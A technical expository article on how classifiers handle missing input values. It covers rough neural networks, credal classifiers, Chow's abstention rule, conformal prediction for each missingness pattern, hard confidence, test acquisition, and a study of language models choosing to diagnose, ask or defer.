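Even if it looks cautious, a prediction of 50 per cent has an average squared error of 0.25 for a condition that affects 10 per cent of patients, compared with 0.09 for a prediction of 10 per cent. It can also lead to bad decisions. If doctors give antibiotics whenever the risk of sepsis exceeds 20 per cent, a prediction of 50 per cent would lead them to treat every patient who has no measurements. An even split also depends on how developers define the classes. If they divide "no sepsis" into "another infection" and "no infection", the predicted chance of sepsis falls from a half to a third without any new information about the patient.

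The 0.5 in the psychosis experiment has a simpler origin. Half of the patients in the balanced training data went into remission, so 0.5 was the base rate there. There is a standard correction for balanced training:

corrected odds = network's odds × (real odds / training odds)

The training odds of remission were 1 and the real odds were 0.67 / 0.33, or about 2, so the correction doubles the odds of each prediction. A prediction of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 2, or a 67 per cent chance of remission. A prediction of 0.8 becomes 0.89. The predictions that Kia and colleagues call indecisive would therefore become moderately confident predictions of remission for every unmeasured patient, which would be correct for patients like those in the trial.

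A prediction of 0.5 can still be useful in software that hides low-confidence results, because there it is in effect an abstention. Suppose hospital software shows a result only when confidence is above 80 per cent. If an unmeasured patient gets a base-rate prediction with 90 per cent confidence in "no sepsis", the software reports that she doesn't have sepsis. If she gets a prediction of 0.5, the software shows nothing.

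If a network outputs 50 per cent when measurements are missing, users cannot distinguish an unmeasured patient from a fully measured one whose conflicting results give her a 50 per cent risk. The fully measured patient may need treatment at once, while the unmeasured patient needs a blood test. It is better to report the base rate as the probability and use a separate output for missing information.

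That separate output is needed even when every probability is correct. Suppose two patients both have a 10 per cent risk of sepsis. One has no measurements, and a lactate result could move her risk to 2 or 60 per cent. The other has a full set of results that indicate a 10 per cent risk. A network that correctly returns the base rate when inputs are missing gives both patients the same probability.

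## Can a network abstain whenever the missing values could change its answer?

One possible way to produce that separate output is to check whether the missing values could change the network's answer. If some possible values would give "sepsis" and others "no sepsis", the network abstains. Robert Nowicki, Rafał Scherer and Leszek Rutkowski published a network of this kind in 2016. It is the one Kia and colleagues cite for its ability to output "I do not know".

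### A missing value as a range

The design is called a rough neural network, after rough sets, a theory about classifying things from incomplete descriptions. *On Classification with Missing Data Using Rough–Neuro–Fuzzy Systems* (Nowicki, 2010) applied the theory to an earlier type of classifier. A description such as "heart rate 110, everything else unknown" fits many possible patients. The classifier accepts if it would put all of them in the class, rejects if it would put none of them there, and gives no decision if it would put only some of them there.

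Nobody can run a network on every possible patient, so the software works with ranges:

1. A measured feature keeps its value. A missing one becomes the whole range it could take, from the lowest value to the highest.
2. Each neuron computes the lowest sum its inputs allow. It uses the low end of a range where the weight is positive and the high end where the weight is negative. The highest sum uses the opposite ends.
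3. The neuron applies its activation function to both sums and passes the two results on as a new range.
4. At the output, the network accepts the class if the whole range is above ½, rejects it if the whole range is below ½, and otherwise abstains.

Suppose a single neuron predicts sepsis from heart rate, blood pressure and lactate, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weights are 2, −1.5 and 1, and the bias is −0.5. The patient's heart rate is 0.9 and her lactate is 0.6.

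| Missing | Lowest sum | Highest sum | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 1.8 − 1.5 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 1.8 − 0 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.9 | 0.60 to 0.87 | Sepsis |
| Blood pressure and heart rate | 0 − 1.5 + 0.6 − 0.5 = −1.4 | 2 − 0 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 2.1 | 0.20 to 0.89 | None |

With only the blood pressure missing, no reading could bring the output below ½, so the neuron can decide without it. Nowicki points out that a test can be unnecessary for this reason, which matters when it is expensive, invasive or unacceptable to the patient. If all three values are missing, the output can range from 0.12 to 0.92, so the neuron abstains. A network can decide without any measurements only if it would give every patient the same decision.

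### Tests on credit data

Nowicki, Seliga and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Analysis of Rough Set–Based Hybrid Classification Systems*, tested two rough neural networks on the records of 30,000 credit card clients, each with 23 features. The task was to predict who would default. They trained the networks on complete records, then deleted values from the test records. For single gaps they tried all 23 possibilities, and for larger numbers they used random selections. They put three other classifiers through the same test, each adapted to work with ranges:

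| Classifier | Undecided, one value missing | Undecided, two missing | Wrong, none missing | Wrong, one missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network 1 | 64.7% | 90.6% | 30.2% | 8.1% |
| Neural network 2 | 92.5% | 99.8% | 28.9% | 1.4% |
| Support vector machine | 86.0% | 96.7% | 29.3% | 2.6% |
| Fuzzy rules | 31.1% | 59.5% | 18.9% | 11.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 11.2% | 14.3% | 38.5% | 30.6% |

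Both networks usually gave no answer when a client was missing just one of 23 values. On a second dataset, of 1,000 German credit applicants with 20 features each, one missing value left 58 or 78 per cent of test cases undecided, and two left 88 or 98 per cent undecided.

The nearest-neighbour classifier answered far more often, but it was the least accurate on complete records and took several hundred times as long as the neural networks. It also seems to have followed a looser rule. On the German training records, its share of wrong decisions rose from 21.3 per cent with nothing missing to 23.3 per cent with two values missing. If it had decided only when the missing values made no difference, this share could not have risen, because every wrong decision would also have been wrong on the complete record.

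### What the guarantee covers

When a rough neural network decides instead of abstaining, it makes the same decision it would have made with the complete record. Nowicki, Grzanek and Hayashi (2020), in *Rough Support Vector Machine for Classification with Interval and Incomplete Data*, state that missing values never cause a wrong classification in this whole family of classifiers, provided that the range used for each missing value contains the true value.

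This holds for every missingness mechanism because it holds for every value in the range, and imputation offers nothing comparable. In the earlier example of the hospital with no lactate test, a rough network would have abstained instead of giving every patient a 1 per cent risk of sepsis.

Even an answer that the missing values could not change may be wrong, because the network also makes mistakes on complete records. With one value missing, neural network 1 decided 35.3 per cent of the credit card cases and got 77 per cent of those right, compared with 70 per cent of all cases when nothing was missing. The decided cases were somewhat easier because they lay further from the boundary between the classes. Nearly a quarter of the decisions were still wrong, so a bank could not treat a decided case as certain.

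The condition about ranges can also fail. If the software takes the range from the training data, that range won't cover a patient whose lactate is higher than any in those data, and the missing value matters most for patients like her.

The network may abstain even when the missing values couldn't change its answer, because the ranges can include outputs it would never produce.

### Why so few cases get an answer

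The ranges don't account for how likely each value is, so most of the abstentions protect against values that hardly ever occur. In the earlier logistic regression with eight independent features and an intercept of 2, each feature would run from about −4 to 4 among 10,000 training patients. One missing value could move the score by 4 in either direction, so the model can decide only when the rest of the score is above 4 or below −4. That leaves 76 per cent of patients undecided, or 99 per cent with two values missing. Yet if the software filled a single gap with the average, the yes-or-no answer would match the one from the complete record for 91 per cent of patients.

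This model has only one layer and its features are independent, so real networks can do worse. The ranges also ignore correlations between features. The credit card data include each client's bills for six consecutive months, and if one bill is missing, the others usually show roughly what it was. A rough network still allows for any value between the smallest and largest bills in the data.

Extra layers can also make a network abstain unnecessarily. Suppose a missing input x lies between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons, A and B, both pass it on unchanged. The output neuron computes A − B + 0.5. In the real network A and B are always equal, so the sum is always 0.5 and the output is 0.62, whatever x is. The rough network has only a range of 0 to 1 for each neuron, without the information that A and B are equal. It calculates a sum between −0.5 and 1.5 and an output between 0.38 and 0.82,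 so it makes no decision. Each further layer can widen the ranges in this way. Nowicki, Seliga and colleagues used networks with two and three layers. The deeper one should abstain more often, but their results don't identify which network had three layers.

A guarantee for imputed records has the same weakness. *Learning from Incomplete Features by Simultaneous Training of Neural Networks* (2020) gives a condition under which a network that classifies the filled-in record correctly must also classify the true one correctly. The filled-in record's score has to clear the decision boundary by more than

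(effect of the fill's error on the first layer) × (norm of each later layer)

where a layer's norm is the most by which it can stretch a signal. If three later layers could each double a signal, the required margin is eight times the effect on the first layer, even if the actual network never amplifies that particular error. The condition also depends on the distance between the fill and the true value, which nobody knows when the network is in use.

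### Tighter bounds

The example with A and B suggests passing on formulas instead of plain ranges. If the software records that both A and B equal x, the sum is x − x + 0.5, so x cancels and the network can decide. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) does this with zonotopes, sets of possible values described by linear expressions that share the same unknowns. The method bounds a linear model's predictions when values are uncertain in the training data, in the new sample or in both. Curved activation functions don't preserve linear expressions exactly, so a deep network would need another approximation at every layer.

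An exact calculation would remove the slack that layers add, but finding the exact output range of a ReLU network is NP-hard. Exact reasoning is easier with simpler classifiers. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) studies exact reasoning about predictions from incomplete inputs. It reports that if a computer can efficiently explain a prediction from complete inputs, it can also do so when some input values are missing.

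Even an exact range includes unlikely values, so the developer has to narrow the range of the input to exclude them. Nowicki, Grzanek and Hayashi suggest using whatever is known about why the value is missing. When they replaced every feature with a range 4 per cent wide around its true value, a support vector machine abstained on 3.5 per cent of test cases in a breast cancer dataset, but on 48 per cent in a diabetes dataset. Narrowing the range also weakens the guarantee. If a regression puts a patient's lactate between 1 and 3 with 95 per cent probability, the guarantee does not hold for one such patient in 20.

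### Zaffalon's case for assuming the worst

Marco Zaffalon and others reached a similar rule from probability theory in 2003. Weighting the missing values by how likely they are requires an assumption about why they are missing, usually that they are missing at random. *Updating with incomplete observations* (de Cooman and Zaffalon, 2014) argues that if nobody knows the reason, the software should compute the probability of each class for every possible completion of the record, and discard a class only if some other class is more probable in all of them. A classifier that returns the remaining set of classes is called a credal classifier.

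Their example is a small medical model in which a smoker has an abnormal chest X-ray. Nobody has established whether she has tuberculosis or bronchitis, or whether she is short of breath. The ordinary calculation gives her a 65 per cent chance of lung cancer, so a conventional classifier would diagnose it. The completions disagree:

- If she has tuberculosis, that already explains the X-ray, and "no cancer" is nine times as probable as cancer.
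- If she has neither tuberculosis nor bronchitis but is short of breath, cancer is about 15 times as probable as "no cancer".

Her chance of cancer is therefore between 10 and 94 per cent, so the credal classifier returns both answers. Assuming the gaps are missing at random, the model's probabilities imply about a 75 per cent chance that cancer would still be the more probable answer once the missing facts were known. Measures based on probability use that figure, but a worst-case rule does not.

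If doctors establish that she has tuberculosis, the classifier no longer abstains. De Cooman and Zaffalon write that it will then "exclude the presence of cancer", but this means only that "no cancer" is more probable in every completion. Her chance of cancer is still 10 per cent, which is too high for any doctor to send her home. The problem is that the classifier compares the probabilities with ½. If doctors investigate whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 5 per cent, every completion supports investigating her, so the same calculation becomes useful. The threshold in a rough neural network could likewise be set to the risk at which doctors act.

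The rule assumes that once all the features are known, the fact that one of them had been missing carries no further information about the class. This assumption fails in the hospital where doctors skip the lactate test for patients who look well, because the decision to skip it reflects signs that aren't among the features. In such cases, De Cooman and Zaffalon treat "missing" as one of the feature's possible values, much as other methods do by adding the mask.

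### How a credal classifier did in tests

Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, built a credal version of naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class. Their version accounts for every way of filling in the missing values in both the training data and the new sample.

The credal classifier was often too cautious. On an artificial dataset with three classes of waveform and 40 features, it returned a single class for 54 per cent of samples when about 2.5 per cent of values were missing, but for only 1.2 per cent of samples when about 7.5 per cent were missing. Ordinary naive Bayes remained about 81 per cent accurate throughout, so it would have been right about most of the samples that the credal classifier left undecided.

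In a dataset about eucalyptus trees, a classifier returned all five classes whenever a tree's "vigour" was missing. Each class had at least one level of vigour that never occurred in its training examples, so some possible value of the missing feature would rule it out. Corani and Zaffalon found that a version of the classifier that assumed values were missing at random classified 35 of these trees correctly.

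They then built a case where the caution was justified. The task was to predict the party of members of the US Congress from three votes. They created an extreme missingness shift by hiding two of the votes for a group of members from one party in the training data, and the same two votes for a group from the other party in the test data. Naive Bayes was 99 per cent accurate on the members for whom the credal classifier gave one answer, but only 37 per cent accurate on the rest, worse than tossing a coin. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing, had put its overall accuracy at 88 per cent, but its accuracy on the test data was 71 per cent. No check on the training data could have revealed the problem, because the values went missing differently in the test data.

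A developer can give up some of this protection so that the classifier abstains less often. Corani and Zaffalon's classifier lets the developer declare that some features are missing at random, and then considers the worst case only for the others. On the waveform data, at the higher rate of missing values, keeping only the 14 most useful features raised the share of samples with a single answer from 1.2 to 10 per cent. Declaring half of those features missing at random then raised it to 58.5 per cent. The developer can also limit the possible values of an individual missing entry, for example by recording that a tree's vigour is one of the three lowest levels.

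### Certain predictions

Worst-case reasoning can also show which missing values are worth filling in. *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (Karlaš, Li and colleagues, 2020) applies it when the training data has missing values but the new sample is complete. The paper calls a prediction certain if the classifier would make it whichever possible completion of the dataset it was trained on. Even ten incomplete records with five candidate values each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible completions.

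A nearest-neighbour classifier can check whether a prediction is certain by testing only the least favourable way of filling in the missing values. To check "sepsis" for a new patient, the software fills the incomplete records of patients without sepsis with the candidate values that bring them closest to the new patient, and the incomplete records of patients with sepsis with the values that take them furthest away. If the classifier still predicts sepsis, it would do so however the missing values were filled in.

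The same shortcut works for other simple classifiers. In an example from *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data* (2023), filling in the missing values in the way least favourable to the leading class lowers its score from 0.25 to 0.17 and raises its rival's from 0.04 to 0.07. The leading class still scores higher, so the prediction is certain. Neural networks have no such shortcut, because changing one training value can alter all of a network's weights.

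Karlaš and colleagues used the idea to decide which incomplete records a person should look up. Their software picks the record whose true value should do most to settle the uncertain predictions, a person looks it up, and the process repeats until every prediction on a validation set of 1,000 samples is certain. In one of four datasets, looking up 15 per cent of the incomplete records was enough, and accuracy on separate test samples rose from 88 per cent with missing values filled in by averages to 97 per cent, the same as with complete data. When records were chosen at random, nearly all of them had to be looked up to reach the same point. The other three datasets needed between 63 and 93 per cent of the incomplete records, although accuracy was usually close to its final level well before every prediction was certain.

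## When should a model abstain, and when should it ask for more data?

A rough neural network abstains whenever some value of a missing feature could change its answer, no matter how unlikely that value is or how little a mistake would matter. A more useful rule also accounts for how likely the prediction is to be wrong and how much worse a wrong answer would be than no answer.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published the standard rule in 1970. Say that an error costs E, an abstention costs A (someone else has to deal with the case), and a correct prediction costs nothing. Predicting the most probable class then costs (1 − confidence) × E on average, while abstaining always costs A. The model should therefore abstain when

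1 − confidence > A / E

If sending a case to a doctor is a fifth as bad as making a wrong prediction, the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 80 per cent. With two classes, confidence never falls below 50 per cent, so a model should never abstain if abstaining is more than half as bad as an error.

The rule gives the lowest average loss only if confidence equals the chance of being right. For example, when the earlier logistic regression, with eight independent features and an intercept of 2, has all eight gaps filled with averages, it is 88 per cent confident. This implies a 12 per cent chance of error, below the 20 per cent limit, so the model answers. Its real chance of error is 27 per cent, so it should have abstained. For every 100 patients with no measurements, answering causes 27 errors, while abstaining would have been as bad as 20 errors.

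If the software copies a random patient's record instead, whether the model abstains depends on chance. The copied record passes the 80 per cent limit 70 per cent of the time, so the model answers for 70 per cent of the patients it has no data on.

The simple rule also treats all errors alike. An unmeasured patient with a 10 per cent risk of sepsis gets 90 per cent confidence in "no sepsis", so the model would answer. But missing a case of sepsis is much worse than giving unnecessary antibiotics. If a missed case costs 50, unnecessary treatment 5 and a review with a blood test 2, the average costs are:

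- "No sepsis": 0.1 × 50 = 5
- "Sepsis": 0.9 × 5 = 4.5
- Abstain: 2

The model should abstain, and it can work this out from the correct base rate.

### Training a network to abstain

Statisticians call prediction with an option to abstain selective prediction. A developer can apply Chow's rule to the output of a finished network, or train the network both to predict and to decide when to abstain. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* describes a way to train such a network. The training loss includes the usual prediction loss for each case the network accepts and a fixed penalty for each case it declines. It also includes a penalty for accepting inputs unlike those in the training data.

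The method was tested on intensive-care records, using networks trained only on patients over fifty to predict deaths among younger ones. A network that abstained when its uncertainty passed a threshold made predictions for 66 per cent of the younger patients, with an average loss of 0.95. The network trained to abstain made predictions for 42 per cent, with an average loss of 0.48. Each abstention counted as a loss of 0.5, so abstaining on every younger patient would have been better than using the threshold and only slightly worse than using the trained network.

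Detecting unfamiliar inputs helps less when a record's missing values have been filled in. For bell-shaped features, training data are densest where every feature is at its average. If averages replace the missing values, the detector would therefore rate a patient with no measurements as the most familiar.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction doesn't need calibrated probabilities. It checks how far off a model was for patients with known outcomes, and uses the result to give each new patient a set of possible answers. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, studied how it works on incomplete records. For a classifier and a target of 90 per cent, the steps are:

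1. Set aside some patients with known outcomes, say 99, and don't train the network on them. These are the calibration patients.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true outcome. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off (90 per cent of 99 + 1). Say it is 0.6.
4. For a new patient, list every class whose score would be no higher than 0.6, which means every class with a probability of at least 0.4.

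A patient with a predicted sepsis risk of 85 per cent gets the set {sepsis}, while one with a risk of 55 per cent gets {sepsis, no sepsis}. The second set must contain the right answer, but it is a form of abstention because it rules nothing out.

The share of sets that contain the true answer is their coverage. In this example, coverage will average between 90 and 91 per cent if no two scores are equal, however bad the network is. An overconfident network gets high scores on the calibration patients, which loosens the cut-off. The guarantee requires only that new patients come from the same source as the calibration patients. Zaffran and colleagues prove that it still holds after imputation, for any missingness mechanism and any imputer that treats all records alike.

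### Why an average guarantee isn't enough

If 900 of 1,000 patients are well measured and their prediction sets have 95 per cent coverage, coverage for the other 100 can be only 45 per cent and average coverage will still be 90 per cent. Missing values make this kind of failure likely because they increase uncertainty more for some patients than for others.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a numerical outcome, such as the sum of eight independent standard normal features plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. With all eight features measured, the shortest interval that contains the outcome 90 per cent of the time has a width of 2 × 1.645 × 1 = 3.3. With none measured, the variance rises from 1 to 9, so the width rises to 2 × 1.645 × 3 = 9.9. The narrower interval would contain the outcome of a patient with no measurements only 42 per cent of the time.

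Zaffran and colleagues found that a neural network's intervals hardly widened as more values went missing, even though the network received the mask, and coverage fell as a result. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) measured coverage in simulations with ten features. Standard conformal prediction on imputed data had an average coverage of 90.6 per cent, but coverage was below 90 per cent for more than 100 of the 1,024 masks and only 61.8 per cent for the worst mask.

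Zaffran and colleagues consider this unfair as well as unsafe. A patient whose results are missing because a device failed should not get a less reliable prediction set than anyone else.

### Restoring the guarantee for each mask

Their solution is to make the calibration patients resemble the new one. If her lactate and creatinine are missing:

1. Keep the calibration patients who have no gaps other than those two.
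2. Delete lactate and creatinine from their records as well.
3. Fill the gaps, run the network and compute the scores as before.
4. Take the cut-off from these scores and use it for her.

Zaffran and colleagues prove that this gives the target coverage for every pattern of missing inputs, if values go missing completely at random and the pattern carries no extra information about the outcome.

The method works particularly well for a patient with no measurements, because the answer then depends on the base rate rather than on the network's unfounded confidence. Every calibration patient's gaps are also gaps in her record, so the software keeps them all. Suppose 100 of 999 calibration patients have sepsis, and the network gives an empty record a 99 per cent probability of "no sepsis". After the software has emptied every record, the 899 patients without sepsis score 0.01 and the 100 with sepsis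 score 0.99. For a target of 95 per cent, the cut-off is the 950th score, which is 0.99, so the set contains both classes. For a target of 80 per cent, the cut-off is 0.01 and the set is {no sepsis}, which is right 90 per cent of the time.

A patient with only one or two gaps is harder, because few calibration patients may qualify. A second version therefore keeps all calibration patients. It adds the new patient's gaps to theirs, and temporarily gives her their gaps too. This uses all the data, but it often produces wider intervals than necessary.

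Zaffran and colleagues also tried both versions on 28,855 trauma patients, predicting platelet levels on arrival at hospital from seven features. Both versions brought coverage closer to 90 per cent for each mask than standard conformal prediction did, and their intervals were shorter. But they left out seven masks with 200 patients or fewer, and the guarantee matters most for rare masks.

A guarantee for each mask can't be informative without assumptions about why values are missing. Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* that, without such assumptions, a method with this guarantee must usually return every possible answer for a mask that hardly ever occurs in the data. In their simulations, the masking method kept its coverage in settings where missingness depended on the features, including unseen ones. It could fail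 when the gaps carried direct information about the outcome, as when doctors skip a test for patients who look well.

Calibrating separately on patients with exactly the same mask would avoid that assumption, but *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) points out that there may be very few such patients.

Fan and colleagues try to remove the assumption by weighting. Their method fills gaps in the calibration records with random draws, hides the features that the new patient lacks, and gives more weight to records typical of patients with her mask. The guarantee holds for every mask and any missingness mechanism if the weights are exactly correct, but in practice a classifier has to estimate them. In a simulation with 100 features, one version reached about 91 per cent coverage and another only 88. The main ten-feature experiment excluded the mask in which every feature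 is missing.

A later method from the same group, described in *Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026), needs no imputation. It uses an ensemble of decision trees and predicts a separate cut-off for each patient from the trees and the mask. The group tested it by predicting how long intensive-care patients stay, with 300 features and 50 masks in the test data. On average, coverage for a mask fell short of 90 per cent by less than half a percentage point. When they replaced the trees with MICE fills and the mask, coverage fell below 90 per cent for 27 of the 50 masks and the average shortfall was 4.9 points, with intervals of about the same width. Even with the trees, the masks with the lowest coverage had hardly ever appeared in the calibration data.

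### Would the missing value change the answer?

A prediction set that contains every class doesn't indicate what to do next. A patient might need one more blood test, or her case might remain uncertain however many tests she has.

Two hypothetical patients, Ruth and Maria, are each missing one test. Ruth's risk of disease will be 55 per cent whatever her result is. Maria's will be either 95 or 15 per cent, and the two results are equally likely, so her risk before the test is also 55 per cent. If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, a model following Chow's rule abstains for both patients, because its chance of error is 45 per cent for each. But Ruth's test would not change the decision, while Maria's would cut the chance of error to 10 per cent on average (5 per cent after one result, 15 after the other).

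Burnett, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Missing Value Uncertainty*, separate these cases with two kinds of confidence:

- **Soft confidence** averages the predicted probabilities over the possible values of the missing features, then takes the highest. It is the chance that the prediction is correct.
- **Hard confidence** finds the predicted class for each possible set of missing values, then takes the share that goes to the most common class. It is the chance that the prediction will stay the same once someone collects the missing values.

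| | Possible risks | Soft confidence | Hard confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 55% or 55% | 0.55 | 1 |
| Maria | 95% or 15% | 0.55 | 0.5 |

Low soft confidence is a reason not to rely on the prediction, while low hard confidence is a reason to collect more data. Unlike the rough neural network's rule, hard confidence depends on how likely each possible value of a missing input is.

Hard confidence doesn't measure how useful a test is, though. If Maria's possible risks were 51 and 49 per cent, her hard confidence would still be 0.5, but the test would barely reduce errors. It is more dangerous to skip a useful test because hard confidence is high. Suppose a patient has a 10 per cent risk of sepsis, and a lactate result would move it to 30 or 2 per cent. Both are below 50 per cent, so her hard confidence in "no sepsis" is 1. But if doctors treat at 20 per cent, the test has a 29 per cent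 chance of changing her treatment.

In an appendix, Burnett and colleagues propose fixing this by weighting each class's probability by how serious it would be to miss that class, before choosing between them. With a weight of 4 on sepsis, the answer switches to sepsis at a risk of 20 per cent, and her hard confidence falls to 0.71. They didn't test this version.

### Estimating hard confidence

Hard confidence can be estimated by generating many plausible sets of missing values and running the classifier on each, but this is slow for images. Burnett and colleagues' estimator, Direct Missing Value (DMV), skips the generating step:

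1. Train an ordinary classifier on complete records.
2. Run it on a complete record and store its prediction.
3. Hide some of the features and give the rest, with the mask, to another network.
4. Train that network to output a distribution over what the stored prediction might be. For two classes this is a curve over probabilities from 0 to 1.
5. At use, draw 1,000 probabilities from the distribution and count how many favour each class.

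To check the estimates, they group test samples by hard confidence, reveal the hidden features and count how many predictions stay the same. The missing value calibration error is the average gap between the two, with each group weighted by size:

Σ (share of samples in the group) × |share of predictions unchanged − average hard confidence|

If the hard confidence in a group is 80 per cent but only 70 per cent of the predictions stay the same, the gap is 0.10. The measure does not depend on whether predictions are correct, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would score a perfect 0. Burnett and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy as well.

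In the main comparison they divided images into 16 squares and hid each with a probability of one half. The figures are calibration errors:

| Images | Average filling, no spread | Network trained with hidden squares, simple guess at the spread | DMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.41 | 0.003 | 0.035 |
| Photographs in ten classes | 0.65 | 0.074 | 0.046 |
| Maps from a computer game | 0.22 | 0.057 | 0.011 |

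A single fill gives no spread of predictions, so its hard confidence is always 1 and its calibration error is the share of predictions that changed. On the photographs, 65 per cent of predictions changed after the hidden squares were revealed.

DMV was best on the photographs and maps but not on the digits, where it was also less accurate than the network trained with hidden squares (93 against 97 per cent). In another test, on faces with the top or bottom half hidden, the slow method filled the gap with 30 generated images. It took about 91 minutes per sample, while DMV took less than a second. The calibration errors, which Burnett and colleagues call comparable, were about 0.006 each for blond hair, but for smiling DMV's was nearly five times as large (0.070 against 0.014). DMV was also less accurate for smiling, at 77 per cent against 86.

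DMV also needs complete training records, which hospitals rarely have, and none of its tests used medical data. DMV is also sensitive to missingness shift. On the game maps, a network trained with mostly empty regions hidden had a calibration error of 0.136 when regions with units were more likely to be hidden. A network trained for that pattern had an error of 0.053.

### Which test to order

Choosing a test requires comparing its benefit with its price. The benefit is

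value of a test = lowest expected cost now − average of the lowest expected cost after the result

Suppose an error costs 100 and a doctor's review costs 20. Without the test, Maria's cheapest option is the review. After the test, the model can answer whatever the result, at an expected cost of 5 or 15, which averages 10. The test therefore saves 10 on average and is worth ordering if it costs less than that. If no doctor were available, the cheapest option without the test would be a guess, at an expected cost of 45, and the test would be worth 35. For Ruth, the test is worth nothing whether or not a doctor is available.

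When several tests are available, the software can calculate the value of each, order the one whose value most exceeds its price, and repeat until no remaining test is worth its price. Researchers call this active feature acquisition. Looking only one step ahead can fail when two results are informative only in combination. Suppose a disease is present whenever exactly one of two markers is high, and each marker is independently high in half of patients. Neither test alone changes the estimated risk, so the software orders neither.

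Many methods use a simpler stopping rule and collect data until confidence is high enough. Burnett and colleagues warn that this rule can keep collecting data after more data has stopped being useful. With a target of 90 per cent confidence, the software would keep ordering tests for Ruth even if none of them could change her 55 per cent risk.

A language model can choose what to ask next and ask it in words. *KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that either asks a simulated patient another question or gives a diagnosis. Before each decision, it searches a network of more than 100,000 medical relationships, taken from World Health Organization guidelines, for evidence it still lacks. On a benchmark of 3,061 cases, it improved accuracy by 3.93 per cent over the best existing method and needed 7.27 fewer turns on average. The number of turns is only a rough measure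 of burden, since a question about a cough counts the same as a request for a biopsy.

### Models that can decide, ask or defer

Ruth and Maria need different responses, but a model that can only answer or abstain can't separate them. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested language models that could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or pass the case to a clinician. The test used 50 synthetic cases covering 49 diseases, each with 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the facts revealed, for a total of 200 test situations.

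The models weren't told how much was hidden. A model that chose to ask received the list of questions still unanswered and picked one. The answer came from the case record, and the model then had to diagnose or defer.

| Model | Decide | Ask | Defer | Asked when nothing was left to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
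| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21% | 25.5% | 2% |

At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Some of the difference may come from the settings, because GPT ran with its reasoning turned off and the others used their defaults. The situations have no agreed right action, so the table can't show which model was too cautious.

Yang and Wu also compared Qwen's own questions with ones picked at random from the same list, in the 105 situations where it had asked a question that could be answered. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68 per cent of the time after its own question and 57 per cent after a random one, though the evidence for this difference was borderline. Its diagnoses were no more accurate after its own question (65 per cent right) than after a random one (67 per cent). Its questions seem to have made it more willing to answer without making it better informed.

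They also gave Qwen the same 200 situations with only two options, to diagnose or abstain:

| | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 68.5% | 54% |
| Correct diagnosis | 52.5% | 39% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 16% | 15% |
| Share of diagnoses that were correct | 77% | 72% |

A model that answers fewer cases should be more accurate on the ones it answers, because it should decline the hardest ones. When Qwen had three options, it answered fewer cases and was less accurate on them, even though it often had an extra fact. It avoided 14 of its 32 earlier errors but lost 43 of its 105 earlier correct diagnoses.

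When all the facts were revealed, wrong diagnoses fell from 18 to 4 per cent, but half of the cases ended with a request for information that didn't exist. Qwen had no indication that the record was complete, so these requests weren't unreasonable, but the patients got neither a diagnosis nor a referral. Software with an "ask" option needs a rule for what happens when nobody can answer.

### Choosing a threshold

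Developers often can't quantify the harm of errors and abstentions. For such cases, *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* suggests plotting the share of cases a model accepts against its average loss on them, and choosing a point with an acceptable balance. For a finished classifier, the developer sorts validation patients with known outcomes by the model's confidence, then gradually lowers the confidence threshold for answering. At each threshold, the plot shows the share of patients who get an answer and the share of those answers that are wrong. The share of patients who get an answer is also called coverage, but it is a different quantity from the coverage of prediction sets.

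A single curve for all patients can hide the problem with filled-in records, so the developer should draw one for each level of missing data. Here are three points from each curve for the eight-feature model, with averages in the gaps:

| Confidence required | All 8 measured: answered / wrong | 4 measured: answered / wrong | None measured: answered / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% / 3% | 48% / 11% | 0% / – |
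| 80% | 70% / 6% | 67% / 15% | 100% / 27% |
| No minimum | 100% / 14% | 100% / 23% | 100% / 27% |

With a threshold of 80 per cent, the model answers for every unmeasured patient but only 70 per cent of fully measured ones. Suppose 80 per cent of patients are fully measured, 15 per cent half measured and 5 per cent unmeasured. On the combined curve, the model answers for 71 per cent of patients with an error rate of 8.4 per cent, which may look acceptable even though the unmeasured 5 per cent account for 23 per cent of the wrong answers.

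If the hospital accepts at most 10 per cent wrong answers in any group, the groups need different confidence thresholds. Fully measured patients can keep the threshold of 80 per cent. Half-measured patients need a threshold of about 92 per cent, at which the model answers for 43 per cent of them. Unmeasured patients all have the same confidence, so their curve is a single point, and the model should abstain for all of them.

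When developers know how bad an abstention is relative to an error, they should set the threshold by the error rate among patients who gain an answer when it is lowered, not by the average error rate. Lowering the threshold for fully measured patients from 90 to 80 per cent adds answers for 16 more patients in every 100, and about 15 per cent of those extra answers are wrong. That is worthwhile if an abstention is a fifth as bad as an error, but not if it is a tenth as bad. Chow's rule would give one threshold for everyone if the probabilities were calibrated at every level of missing data, so separate thresholds are a way to compensate for miscalibration.

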